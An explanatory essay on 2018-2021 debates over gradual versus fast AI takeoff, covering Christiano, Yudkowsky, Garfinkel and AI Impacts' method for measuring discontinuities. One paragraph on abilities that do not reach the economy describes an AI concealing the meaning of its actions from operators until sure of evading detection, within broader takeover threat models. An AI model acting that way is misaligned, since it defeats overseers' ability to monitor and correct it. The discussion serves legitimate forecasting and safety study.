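# Predictions of gradual AI takeoff from 2018 to 2021, scored against AI progress since 2022

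## What was predicted between 2018 and 2021

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it would arrive in one abrupt step or after a long run of slightly weaker systems that had already changed the world. They call this transition "takeoff". Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. People who agree on the date of AGI can still disagree about takeoff. Two people may both expect AGI in 2040, for example, but disagree about whether weaker systems will already have changed the world by 2039.

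Between 2018 and 2021, several researchers argued that AI would probably advance without large jumps, and that it would visibly change the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. They made these arguments in blog posts, a conference talk, a podcast interview and an informal note. Their claims differed, and most of the researchers hedged. All of them were responding to an older view that takeoff would be more sudden.

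### The older view

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later collected the posts, a transcript of a 2011 in-person debate, and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky expected capability to rise fast, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He also expected the rise to be local, with one system pulling so far ahead of everything else that it could quickly produce technology people would need decades to develop. This would happen mainly through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at designing AI builds a version of itself that is even better at it. Hanson expected something closer to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which inventions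 accumulate over decades or centuries and nobody can point to the moment when it happened. He also thought that the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains running as software. According to a later account of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, this assumption probably makes his position less relevant now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

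In the same account, Yudkowsky's expected takeoff lasts anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. That is a wider range than his own 2008 wording allowed. The difference affects scoring because a steep rise in capabilities over three years would fit the wider range but contradict his original wording.

The terms for takeoff speeds came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Kokotajlo summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. He measured takeoff from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, so his three speeds describe what happens after AGI, while the writers who followed him were mostly interested in what happens before it.

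The speed of takeoff mattered largely because it affected how people should prepare. If a single project could go from unimpressive software to overwhelming power in a week, researchers would have to solve every safety problem in advance, without trials, and whoever controlled that project would control the outcome. Gradual progress would provide warnings, weaker systems to test and time for governments to act, but many companies and states would be competing, with no one in charge.

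### The gradualists

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), one of two main texts published that February, contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across many groups. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend), expected the continuous acceleration. He proposed a test based on world output, the total the world's economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

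The test was based on the expectation that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. The first might push economic growth to about 50% a year and the second to 100%, and Christiano guessed that the two would be years apart, rather than months or decades. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and nearly as useful.

Christiano described fast takeoff as the opposite case, in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Weaker systems may matter somewhat, but their effects are negligible compared with those of the real AGI. In a written exchange about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky said this was not his view. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, so no year of 3,000% growth would ever appear in the statistics. Yudkowsky disliked the doubling test, but the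 two still disagreed about something observable. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI that consumes the solar system in a few days counts as the latter.

Kokotajlo looked for historical precedents for a takeoff faster than Christiano's slow takeoff and found only two apparent ones in estimates of world output that reach back into prehistory. In each, output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One fell between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The other fell between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, coinciding with the beginnings of agriculture, but is less certain because the records are so sparse.

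The second text of February 2018 was *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, the group led by the researcher Katja Grace. It defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure of progress well above its past trend, and expresses its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed to be rare across technology in general. In an unfinished investigation, AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases. The group found none of the arguments for treating AGI as an exception convincing, but it called the matter an open question. It would think further jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress turned out to contain even one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been working to improve.

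Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the arguments for AI risk in a 2018 talk called "How sure are we about this AI stuff?" He developed his doubts in a long interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He said that many of the classic arguments assume a "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI consists for years of narrow tools that leave the world much as it was. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that is about as capable as a person along most dimensions.

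He contrasted this with a "smooth expansion" scenario, in which AI systems collectively become able to do more tasks each year that previously only people could do. Generality is a matter of degree, and individual systems gradually become more general. The length of time over which a system can pursue a task, and how independently it works, may also grow smoothly. Under these assumptions, the first system able to do everything a person can do would already be far better than people at most of those things, and there would be many other highly capable systems with different strengths when it arrived.

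Lempel asked Garfinkel whether one of those narrow systems might be good at programming AI and so leap to AGI. Garfinkel answered that applied science involves many different tasks, such as designing a chip, building the factory and securing the materials. He expected machines to take over a growing share of these tasks, with no single year in which science became automated.

He thought the most likely outcome was perhaps a messy mixture of systems that is gradual in some way and hard to describe. He discussed smooth expansion without forecasting it, and gave equal attention to his colleague Eric Drexler's idea that very general systems may never play a large role because specialised ones often do better.

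Matthew Barnett and Sammy Martin discussed continuous takeoff on online forums for AI safety researchers. Barnett's 2019 post described common misconceptions about it, chiefly the assumption that continuous progress has to be slow. Martin's 2020 post distinguished discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. He thought researchers had been right to become less confident that AI progress would be discontinuous, but that history contains enough real jumps that predicting one for AI does not carry an enormous burden of proof. He wrote that jumps happen when a technology cannot work at all until every piece is in place, as with nuclear weapons, or when so few people are working on a problem that a small team can leap ahead, as with early aircraft.

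### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

People often used "hard takeoff" without making clear which of two events they meant. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, called these events "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath". In a sudden emergence, AGI arrives abruptly, with no nearly comparable systems before it. In an explosive aftermath, change is extremely fast once AGI exists.

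Neither claim implies the other. A brain in a box could appear overnight and then improve only at the pace of ordinary engineering. AGI could also arrive after twenty years of visible, incremental progress, and the world could still change beyond recognition in the following year. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that earlier writers had discussed rapid change after AGI at length but had treated its sudden arrival as background, and he wanted to examine the sudden arrival.

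Christiano thought that researchers in his field broadly agreed that progress would be very rapid by the time AI reached human level. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about the years before that point. Evidence from before AGI can therefore count for or against its sudden emergence, but the prediction of explosive progress afterward can't be tested until AGI exists.

### Why "slow" did not mean late or safe

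The name "slow takeoff" was misleading, because the predicted change was fast. A world economy that doubles in four years is growing at about 19% a year, several times faster than it does now, and Christiano expected growth to speed up from there. A transition that takes a few years counts as moderate on Bostrom's scale. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay discusses a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

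Christiano argued that a slow takeoff meant AI would have large effects *sooner*, because weaker systems would transform the world before superintelligence arrived. Martin added that if AI sped up AI research throughout, development would take less time overall than if the help came only at the end. Yudkowsky objected, in the exchange with Christiano, that "sooner" was misleading. The effects would come earlier relative to superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to be further from the present day. He is right that the two comparisons differ, and a slow takeoff does not by itself imply a date for those effects.

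On safety, Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff would give policymakers time to understand AI and researchers time to experiment, but only a few years, in a world changing so quickly that people could easily fail anyway. He thought neither slow nor fast takeoff was strictly easier to handle. Garfinkel was somewhat more hopeful because he expected smaller failures to expose serious problems first. But he cited climate change as a danger that everyone can see coming and that he thought people were not handling well enough.

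### Six claims that can be checked

These texts contain six claims specific enough to compare with events. The comparison requires distinguishing four things. The first is a jump in capability, meaning a one-time advance far above the past trend. The second is a change of slope, meaning a lasting rise in the rate of progress, which Christiano expected. The third is a surge in public attention, which can happen within a week while the underlying systems improve at their usual pace. The fourth is surprise among forecasters, which can occur even when the trend is steady if they guessed too low.

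The gradualists gave few probabilities. The clearest is Christiano's. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. For the other predictions, the firmness ratings in the table are based on how each person worded the claim.

| Claim | Who held it | How firmly | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No single advance worth ten or more years of earlier progress, on a measure people care about | AI Impacts most directly; Christiano, Barnett and Martin in general terms | Moderately: such jumps are rare, and AI Impacts calls the question open | One such jump on a measure that researchers were already trying to improve |
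| 2. World output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one | Christiano | About two chances in three | A one-year doubling with no complete four-year doubling before it |
| 3. AI earns very large revenue before AGI | Christiano, above all in the 2021 discussions | Fairly firmly, as a consequence of claim 2 | AGI arriving while the AI industry is still small |
| 4. AGI arrives in a world that AI has already visibly disrupted | Christiano, who wrote that "crazy stuff is already happening" by then; Garfinkel as one possibility | Firmly by Christiano, tentatively by Garfinkel | AGI arriving in a world that still looks like 2018 |
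| 5. Progress is smooth in crowded fields, and jumps come mainly in neglected ones | Christiano and Martin | Firmly as a tendency, with nuclear weapons as an admitted exception | A large jump in a field where many well-funded teams were competing |
| 6. Abilities arrive unevenly, across many systems | Garfinkel, drawing partly on Drexler | Tentatively: one scenario among several | One system gaining nearly all human abilities at about the same time, with nothing comparable before it |

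## The arguments for gradual progress and the replies to them

Christiano's main argument for a slow takeoff is short. It has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.
3. AI's effect on the world will therefore grow gradually, and the most powerful systems will appear in a world that weaker ones have already changed.

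Christiano also made an economic argument. He argued that if a company could raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AGI that would merely transform the world. That earlier AGI would have earned enormous profits for six months.

The conclusion follows only from strong versions of both premises. The slightly worse AI has to come years earlier, because Christiano's test allows four years for world output to double. The second premise has to claim both that nearly the same technology produces nearly the same abilities and that nearly the same abilities produce nearly the same effect on the world. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky used different examples against each claim, and an example that weakens one often doesn't affect the other.

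### How much earlier the weaker version comes

Yudkowsky accepted that a new technology nearly always has a weaker predecessor, but denied that the predecessor has to come much earlier or matter much. Before physicists at the University of Chicago built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, an almost self-sustaining one existed for about an hour. Earlier experiments with nuclear systems had produced little net power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but none of these was an aeroplane that already flew at a fifth of its speed.

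In a nuclear pile, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Over 10,000 rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about a 22,000th of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold, even though the two piles are almost identical in design. Yudkowsky used these two factors as a model of self-improving AI, in which he expected a small design improvement to make a similarly large difference to the output.

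When the discussion continued a week later, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, got Christiano and Yudkowsky to state their disagreement more exactly. She asked how likely they thought AI was to go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours, two years, or something in between. Christiano ruled out two hours, because an AI that needs two years to make the leap would exist before one that needs two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would exist first, but he doubted that it would have a lead of more than two years. If its lead were shorter than that, the faster system would overtake it.

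The people in the conversation disagreed about the length of the gap, but nobody disputed the first premise as Christiano worded it. Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need for the leap halves every year at the current rate of progress in hardware and software. That would put about thirteen years between the two-year system and the two-hour one, though he expected progress to speed up once AI took over the research. Yudkowsky gave no number of his own, but he thought there was probably a threshold below which the leap never happens. He did not believe that GPT-3, the largest language model OpenAI had released by then, would manage it even with a billion times as long to think.

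### Chimps and humans

The best-known evidence against the second premise comes from evolution. Yudkowsky argued, using figurative percentages, that chimps have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the impact on their environment. According to this argument, natural selection had time to add relatively few genes, yet humans gained a huge range of abilities that chimps lack. Brains selected for chipping flint axes and outwitting other humans were general enough to build nuclear plants without any further change to their design. Some small modification of a chimp-like brain must therefore yield much more ability, and AI researchers might come across a similar modification.

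Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimps for usefulness. It selects for reproductive success, which changes smoothly, while other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers will select for usefulness from the start, so usefulness should improve smoothly. AI Impacts gave the same answer and added that selecting for human-like success could probably produce an agent with a chimp-sized brain that was human-like but somewhat less capable. AI Impacts also questioned whether individual intelligence explains human success at all. Language lets people share what they discover, which may account for much of the difference between humans and chimps.

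Yudkowsky considered this an argument from ignorance. He agreed that evolution optimised for different things, but argued that the step from chimp to human still shows that a small change in design can greatly increase generality, whatever the optimisation target. He granted that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people optimise for generality directly. He said GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games, already had a "weirdly shallow" generality, covering wide areas without the depth of a chimp. This was a real concession, because Christiano's argument needs broad but shallow intermediates of this kind, which evolution never produced.

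The post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, which holds only if evolution neglected simple changes that would have made chimps much better at accumulating culture, and if people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. The post reports only a slight shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff and calls its arguments speculative. A commenter thought this too mild. If no simple change would have improved chimps this way, the commenter argued, then human ancestors crossed a fairly sharp transition, and the default expectation should be that neural networks will cross one too as developers train larger ones on more data.

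Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what changed between chimps and humans. Christiano guessed that it was mostly the number of neurons, along with more of the same changes already under way in primates. Yudkowsky thought better brain "algorithms" had to come first, so that extra neurons became worth the resources they used. He pointed out that elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones, and that large dinosaurs could have fed a bigger brain with a smaller share of their food. If size were enough, he argued, one of them should have evolved human-level intelligence long ago. Cotra answered that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. She also noted that Yudkowsky's examples showed an innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, a much longer stretch than the one between chimps and humans. Yudkowsky replied that his model did not require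 a major innovation in the shorter stretch in the same way, although he expected that many brain genes had changed during it.

If the size explanation is right, the hominid case suggests that a modest increase in computation could bring a disproportionate gain in ability. AI Impacts treats this as a separate argument and answers that developers would not leave such an easy improvement unused until the end. They would already be running very large systems by the time they neared AGI, so a jump would require the opportunity for such a gain to appear suddenly. Yudkowsky said that intelligence would be less frightening if size explained the difference. The evolutionary record shows that an abrupt gain in general ability is possible, but not how likely one is when engineers are looking for that gain and selling each partial success.

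### AlphaGo as a disputed case

Yudkowsky's main example from AI was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He argued that it added very little to what it inherited from earlier neural networks, yet broke the trend in Go. If he was right, similar technology produced very different ability, contrary to the second premise.

Christiano first argued that the break in Go progress was smaller than people remembered. In his conversation with colleagues, he measured playing strength in stones, the unit used for handicaps. Programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and had reached a strong amateur level in 2012. About four years later, the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones explained by faster hardware. The remaining gain was close to the old trend. The self-taught successor, which Christiano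 called AlphaZero, then added about eight more stones. After allowing for the extra computation, he estimated that it was five or six years ahead of the trend.

Yudkowsky objected that someone might have searched for a unit that made the past seem predictable. He suggested using Elo instead, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Christiano replied that his trend came from a graph published in 2014, before AlphaGo, and redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. That was sixteen years of progress in five, which put AlphaZero eleven years ahead of the trend. Hardware accounted for at least two of those eleven years, and matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences at the top. Christiano's final best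 guess was about ten years, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5".

Ten years is also the threshold above which AI Impacts calls discontinuities rare. Using a trend drawn before the event, a leading gradualist had estimated that one AI result was a jump of roughly that size. However, the estimate covers a series of DeepMind systems, and each individual advance was smaller. AI Impacts had heard the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system, but had not investigated it. The group also wondered whether anyone had previously tried to improve on that measure.

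Christiano thought AlphaGo showed what happens when a large laboratory enters a field in which single programmers had been setting the records. Even then the jump was worth years of progress, not decades, and he did not expect anything similar where many laboratories were already spending heavily. Yudkowsky emphasised that nobody in the field had announced a year earlier that programs were about to beat top professionals. He found the first AlphaGo more shocking than its successor, even though he thought the successor might be the larger achievement. His memory of the shock is evidence of what forecasters expected, not of how capable the programs were. By Christiano's Elo figures, most of the jump in capability came after the moment that surprised people.

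### Abilities that do not reach the economy

Several of Yudkowsky's replies question only whether growing AI ability would have much effect on the world. His simplest example was regulation. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then spent years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change little. He also said that a car that drives itself properly in 99% of situations is almost worthless economically. Someone could build new cities with fenced roads only for such cars, but he thought nobody would. He expected AI to make little difference to economic growth until a system was powerful enough to bypass the rules.

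Concealment could have a similar effect. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators will do nothing suspicious if it expects them to notice the other 5%. Once it is certain of hiding everything, it can act, so its behaviour may change suddenly even if its ability to deceive grew steadily. Operators may also keep a system's abilities secret if revealing them would attract attention before the system can do anything decisive.

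Yudkowsky added that Christiano's four-year doubling needs an oddly specific kind of AI, one general enough to double the world economy but not general enough to improve itself or build something better. It would also have to be adopted across the economy quickly, and four years would have to pass without anyone else finding a more general design. He complained that gradualists never described such a system concretely.

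Christiano and Cotra replied that they expected rapid growth to begin in computer chips, data centres, factories, robots, solar panels, logistics, and hardware and software research, rather than in housing and medicine, Yudkowsky's favourite examples. Much of this work is lightly regulated and out of public view. Cotra noted that Google was already using machine learning to distribute work among its own AI chips, and that no regulator had interfered. Christiano also thought it unlikely that every government in the world would refuse to build. He guessed that making and developing hardware and software would make up 10–20% of the economy by the time AI took over its own improvement.

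If regulation holds AI back, weak economic growth can accompany smoothly rising abilities, so it isn't evidence that a jump in capability is coming. Large AI revenues before AGI would be evidence against the regulation reply, but they wouldn't answer the argument from chimps and humans.

### Other reasons to expect a jump

AI Impacts examined a longer list of arguments for a discontinuity near AGI. None convinced the group, but it named evidence that would change its mind about most of them.

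The first argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm. Evolution seems to have found it quickly, and the mental moves used in playing Go may be most of what other intellectual work requires. A valuable technology that takes only one or two insights would arrive in one or two large steps. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, but large jumps have been rare. The argument would be strong if intelligence were unusually simple even among inventions, and if simple inventions caused jumps more often than the group had found. Researchers may also already have the algorithm, in which case they lack only the hardware.

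Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was such an insight. Yudkowsky presented it as the key to text prediction. Christiano replied that the design it replaced, with some maintenance, trailed it by a factor of only about three at modelling language. He saw the transformer as a useful improvement that developers could trade off against somewhat larger models.

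Deployment scaling is the worry that once one AGI exists, its makers can run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts pointed out that nearly every product, especially software, is expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers at once, but it replaces a slightly worse audio player on each of them. Copying an AGI would produce a jump only if the AGI was already far better than the software it replaced, so copying can enlarge an existing discontinuity but can't create one. This counterargument depends on Christiano's first premise, and someone who doubts that a slightly worse AI will already be widely in use has no reason to accept the counterargument.

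AI Impacts uses the phrase "starting high" for a technology that performs impressively in its first version. The first aeroplane, for example, was about 40 feet wide, and its builders did not have to start with atom-sized planes and work up. By the same argument, AGI might introduce an important new quality at a high level. AI Impacts replied that wingspan was never important in itself, and that a new quality important enough to transform the economy would also cause a jump in some broader measure that people had long tracked, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Among the jumps it had documented that were equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, only nuclear weapons seemed arguably very important. The others included high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes.

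The argument from uneven skills is that a machine must be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. A car that drives safely in all conditions may be much better than a human driver at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when such cars arrive. AI Impacts answered that the same would happen whenever one process replaces another, and that people usually adopt the machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do when they let computers navigate. This doesn't work for every skill, because a human driver can't use a computer's reaction speed. Garfinkel had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same unevenness, arguing that if skills arrive separately, many of them will be in use before any system has the full set.

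AI Impacts' answer to the argument from payoff thresholds directly contradicts Yudkowsky. The argument is that steady technical progress can still suddenly change what a technology is worth. For example, boats may improve a little every year, but their value jumps in the year they become good enough to reach the next island. Yudkowsky's examples of concealment and self-driving cars have this form. AI Impacts replied that value should usually change more smoothly than technical performance, and gave the example of a gun.

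Suppose that guns fire at 100 metres per second, and that a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once it passes 500 metres per second. If an ordinary gun is worth $100 to a buyer, a fast one is worth $10,000. Gun makers will therefore pay for exotic materials and expensive engineering to build a fast gun, and they will start selling as soon as they can make one for slightly less than $10,000, perhaps $9,900. Bullet speed then jumps from 100 to 500 metres per second in a single product. But the maker and the buyer together gain only $100 from the first fast gun, which is its $10,000 value minus the $9,900 it cost to make. Their gain grows later, as production becomes cheaper.

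The group called this a theoretical argument and did not know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons fit it to some degree. They were a huge jump in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in destruction per dollar. The example also assumes that manufacturers know 500 metres per second matters and can reach it by spending more. If reaching it takes an idea nobody has had, extra money may not help, and the first person to have the idea keeps the gain. In one variant of the argument, the threshold is the point at which machines can compete with humans, since so much of the economy depends on human labour. AI Impacts replied that people differ widely in skill and that machines will overtake them at different times in different tasks.

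### Crowded fields

The gun example is one case of a more general argument about investment. Where many well-funded groups compete, they take the easy gains early and then make a long series of small ones. In their exchange, Christiano told Yudkowsky that single projects will often leap forward after learning a trick that others already use, but that the best system in a crowded field won't. He saw only slow progress in translation, image recognition and self-driving cars. He saw the big jumps in areas where few people worked because the results did not matter much.

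To apply this to AGI, Christiano had to predict that the field would be crowded by the time it mattered. In 2021 he put spending on AI research and development at about $10 billion a year and on hardware research at about $100 billion, and he expected both to grow until the total reached the trillions. He thought it would be hard for anyone to pull far ahead once hundreds of billions had been invested. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. In that case the money would have arrived too suddenly for competition to keep progress gradual.

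Yudkowsky objected that whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly one defines it. Companies were spending billions on "Better Software" when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips was building a Go program. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a small part of all research on machines for travel, and the first nuclear pile a small part of all military research. AGI could likewise come from an odd prototype at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry, in which case the industry's total investment would be little evidence of how many people had tried that approach.

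In the later conversation with colleagues, Christiano replied that AlphaGo does not support this. Hardly anyone had been investing in better Go programs, so it was not a case of people searching in slightly the wrong place. For AGI to be similar, hardly anyone could be trying to gain a decisive advantage from AI, which he found implausible. He also argued that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, and that as it improved, aviation became an industry with many competitors. He accepted the atomic bomb as the most extreme case he knew, but even that took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

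The boundary objection is still a good one, because Christiano's answer lets us identify crowded fields only in hindsight. The rule that jumps happen in neglected areas could become circular if people call an area neglected because a jump happened there. To avoid this, one has to count the teams working to improve a particular measure, and the money they spend, before looking at the results. Christiano's own test was close to this. He would be surprised if research spending produced something worth far more than it cost, but not by a tenfold return in a case picked because it went well.

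Yudkowsky also doubted that investors are as alert as the argument requires. He said Christiano's picture doesn't allow for what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, which are knowable facts about what will work that few people yet know. He cited the Chinese property company Evergrande, whose troubles he had read about several weeks before related share prices fell sharply. If traders react late to public news, he saw no reason to expect technology companies to fund every promising route to AGI on time. He added that some companies stay ahead even in the crowded chip industry, such as the manufacturer TSMC and the designer Nvidia. Christiano predicted that competition would erode Nvidia's high prices, but admitted that he had lost a similar bet with his own portfolio the year before.

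### What each side rules out

Both men agreed that a view deserves credit only for predictions made in advance. The table lists observations that came up in their two conversations and how each man regarded them. All of them would have to be made before the end of the world as Yudkowsky imagines it, or before a comparably drastic transformation.

| Observation | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
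| World output doubles over four years | Expects it | Rules it out with great confidence |
| AI pushes world growth to 10% in one year | Thinks it very likely | Doubts it but does not rule it out |
| AI earns trillions of dollars a year across the economy | Expects it | Close to ruling it out, except in some unregulated niche |
| Someone spends $1 billion on AI and is soon earning $100 billion a year from it | Rules it out | Permits it but does not expect it, because of regulation |
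| A system powerful enough to end the world appears with no comparable system years earlier | Rules it out | Expects something like it |
| AI for programming makes little money for five years | Would not be very surprised | Would not be very surprised |
| AI for programming suddenly leaps in value | Would be surprised | Would not be very surprised |

Christiano's column contains more predictions that could be proved wrong in the near future. As an exception to his forecast of gradual progress, he thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds.

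Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a distinctive prediction about the period before AI far exceeds human level. Yudkowsky answered that his more confident claims apply only after that point. He would be only mildly surprised by ten more years in which AI became important without reaching AGI, and he said both of them would extrapolate straight lines for the near term. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky couldn't count AlphaGo or GPT-3 as successes for a view that allows almost anything before the end. They did eventually find a near-term disagreement to bet on, about the maths olympiad.

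That is fair, but because of the same vagueness, Yudkowsky also loses little when a trend stays smooth. He said this might happen, so it counts against him only to the extent that Christiano gave it a higher probability, and it takes many such trends to show whose view is better. Yudkowsky did name one observation that could favour his reading of the hominid case and be made before any catastrophe. If language models stopped improving with size and needed a new design to get much further, he said, this would suggest that humans differ from chimps in kind. Christiano thought that counting *any* new design made the test far too easy to meet, since OpenAI had already made small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Yudkowsky said those changes did not count but the transformer did. He declined to explain how he told the two apart, because he did not want to tell AI developers which innovations to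 look for.

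## How to measure a discontinuity, and what one in AI would look like

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress it represents at the earlier rate. A ship twice as big as any before it represents about 70 years of progress if ships have been growing by 1% a year, but only two years if they have been doubling every two years. Measuring in years makes it possible to compare jumps in ship size with jumps in explosives or chess programs. It also makes the same proportional increase count for less in a field that is already moving fast, as AI is.

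### The method, step by step

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019.

1. Choose a measure, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean of seeds in a day, and collect the record value at each date.
2. Work out the average yearly rate of progress up to the last record before the suspected jump.
3. Extend that trend to the date of the new record, and find how far the new record exceeds it.
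4. Divide the excess by the past yearly rate.

In the group's example, a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The trend predicted 610, so the excess is 190 units, or 95 years of progress. For any trend that rises by a steady amount each year, the formula is:

size in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ yearly rise − years since the previous value

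An exponential trend multiplies by a steady factor instead, so the calculation uses doublings:

size in years = (doublings from the previous value to the new one × doubling time) − years since the previous value

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new value to the previous one. If the measure in the example had been growing exponentially by a third of a percent a year, which is also 2 units a year at a level of 600, the same jump would equal about 81 years of progress instead of 95.

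The researchers make several judgements before using either formula. They assume that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and they lean towards exponential in ambiguous cases. They calculate the average rate from the trend's first and last points rather than fitting a line through all of them. If progress speeds up, they start a new trend only after two surprising records in a row. They skip any record that has fewer than two earlier points for comparison or a likely gap in the data just before it.

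Because the formula subtracts the years since the previous record, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress all at once doesn't count as a jump. AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it is worth at least ten years and "large" if it is worth at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

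### What the historical study found

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported results for 37 technological trends. The project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015), updated in the same month as Grace's report, counts 38. Ten events were large, robust discontinuities, each equal to more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure.

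| Event | Year | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
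| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

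Another five events were robust discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts lists them as the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, a set of pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. A further 48 events beat the best-guess trend by ten years or more, but the earlier data were too sparse or uneven for this to mean much.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump, and twenty contained a jump of some kind. On average, a trend had about one chance in a thousand of a large, robust jump in any given year. AI Impacts treats its rates as a loose upper bound because the researchers looked for trends that people already suspected of jumping, by asking on Facebook and Quora and offering a bounty. Even so, Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though "still not that common".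 Her conclusion somewhat weakens the group's 2018 claim that jumps of more than ten years are rare.

The 16 trends that tracked a product feature other than its main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This fits the gradualists' claim that progress is smoother where people are working hard to improve what is being measured. The Atlantic speed records fit it too. Passenger liners got faster in small steps while they competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial honour for the fastest crossing. Once aeroplanes took over, fewer people seem to have tried for the record, and progress became less even. AI Impacts called this weak support for the idea, and Grace listed the effect of effort among the questions she had not yet answered.

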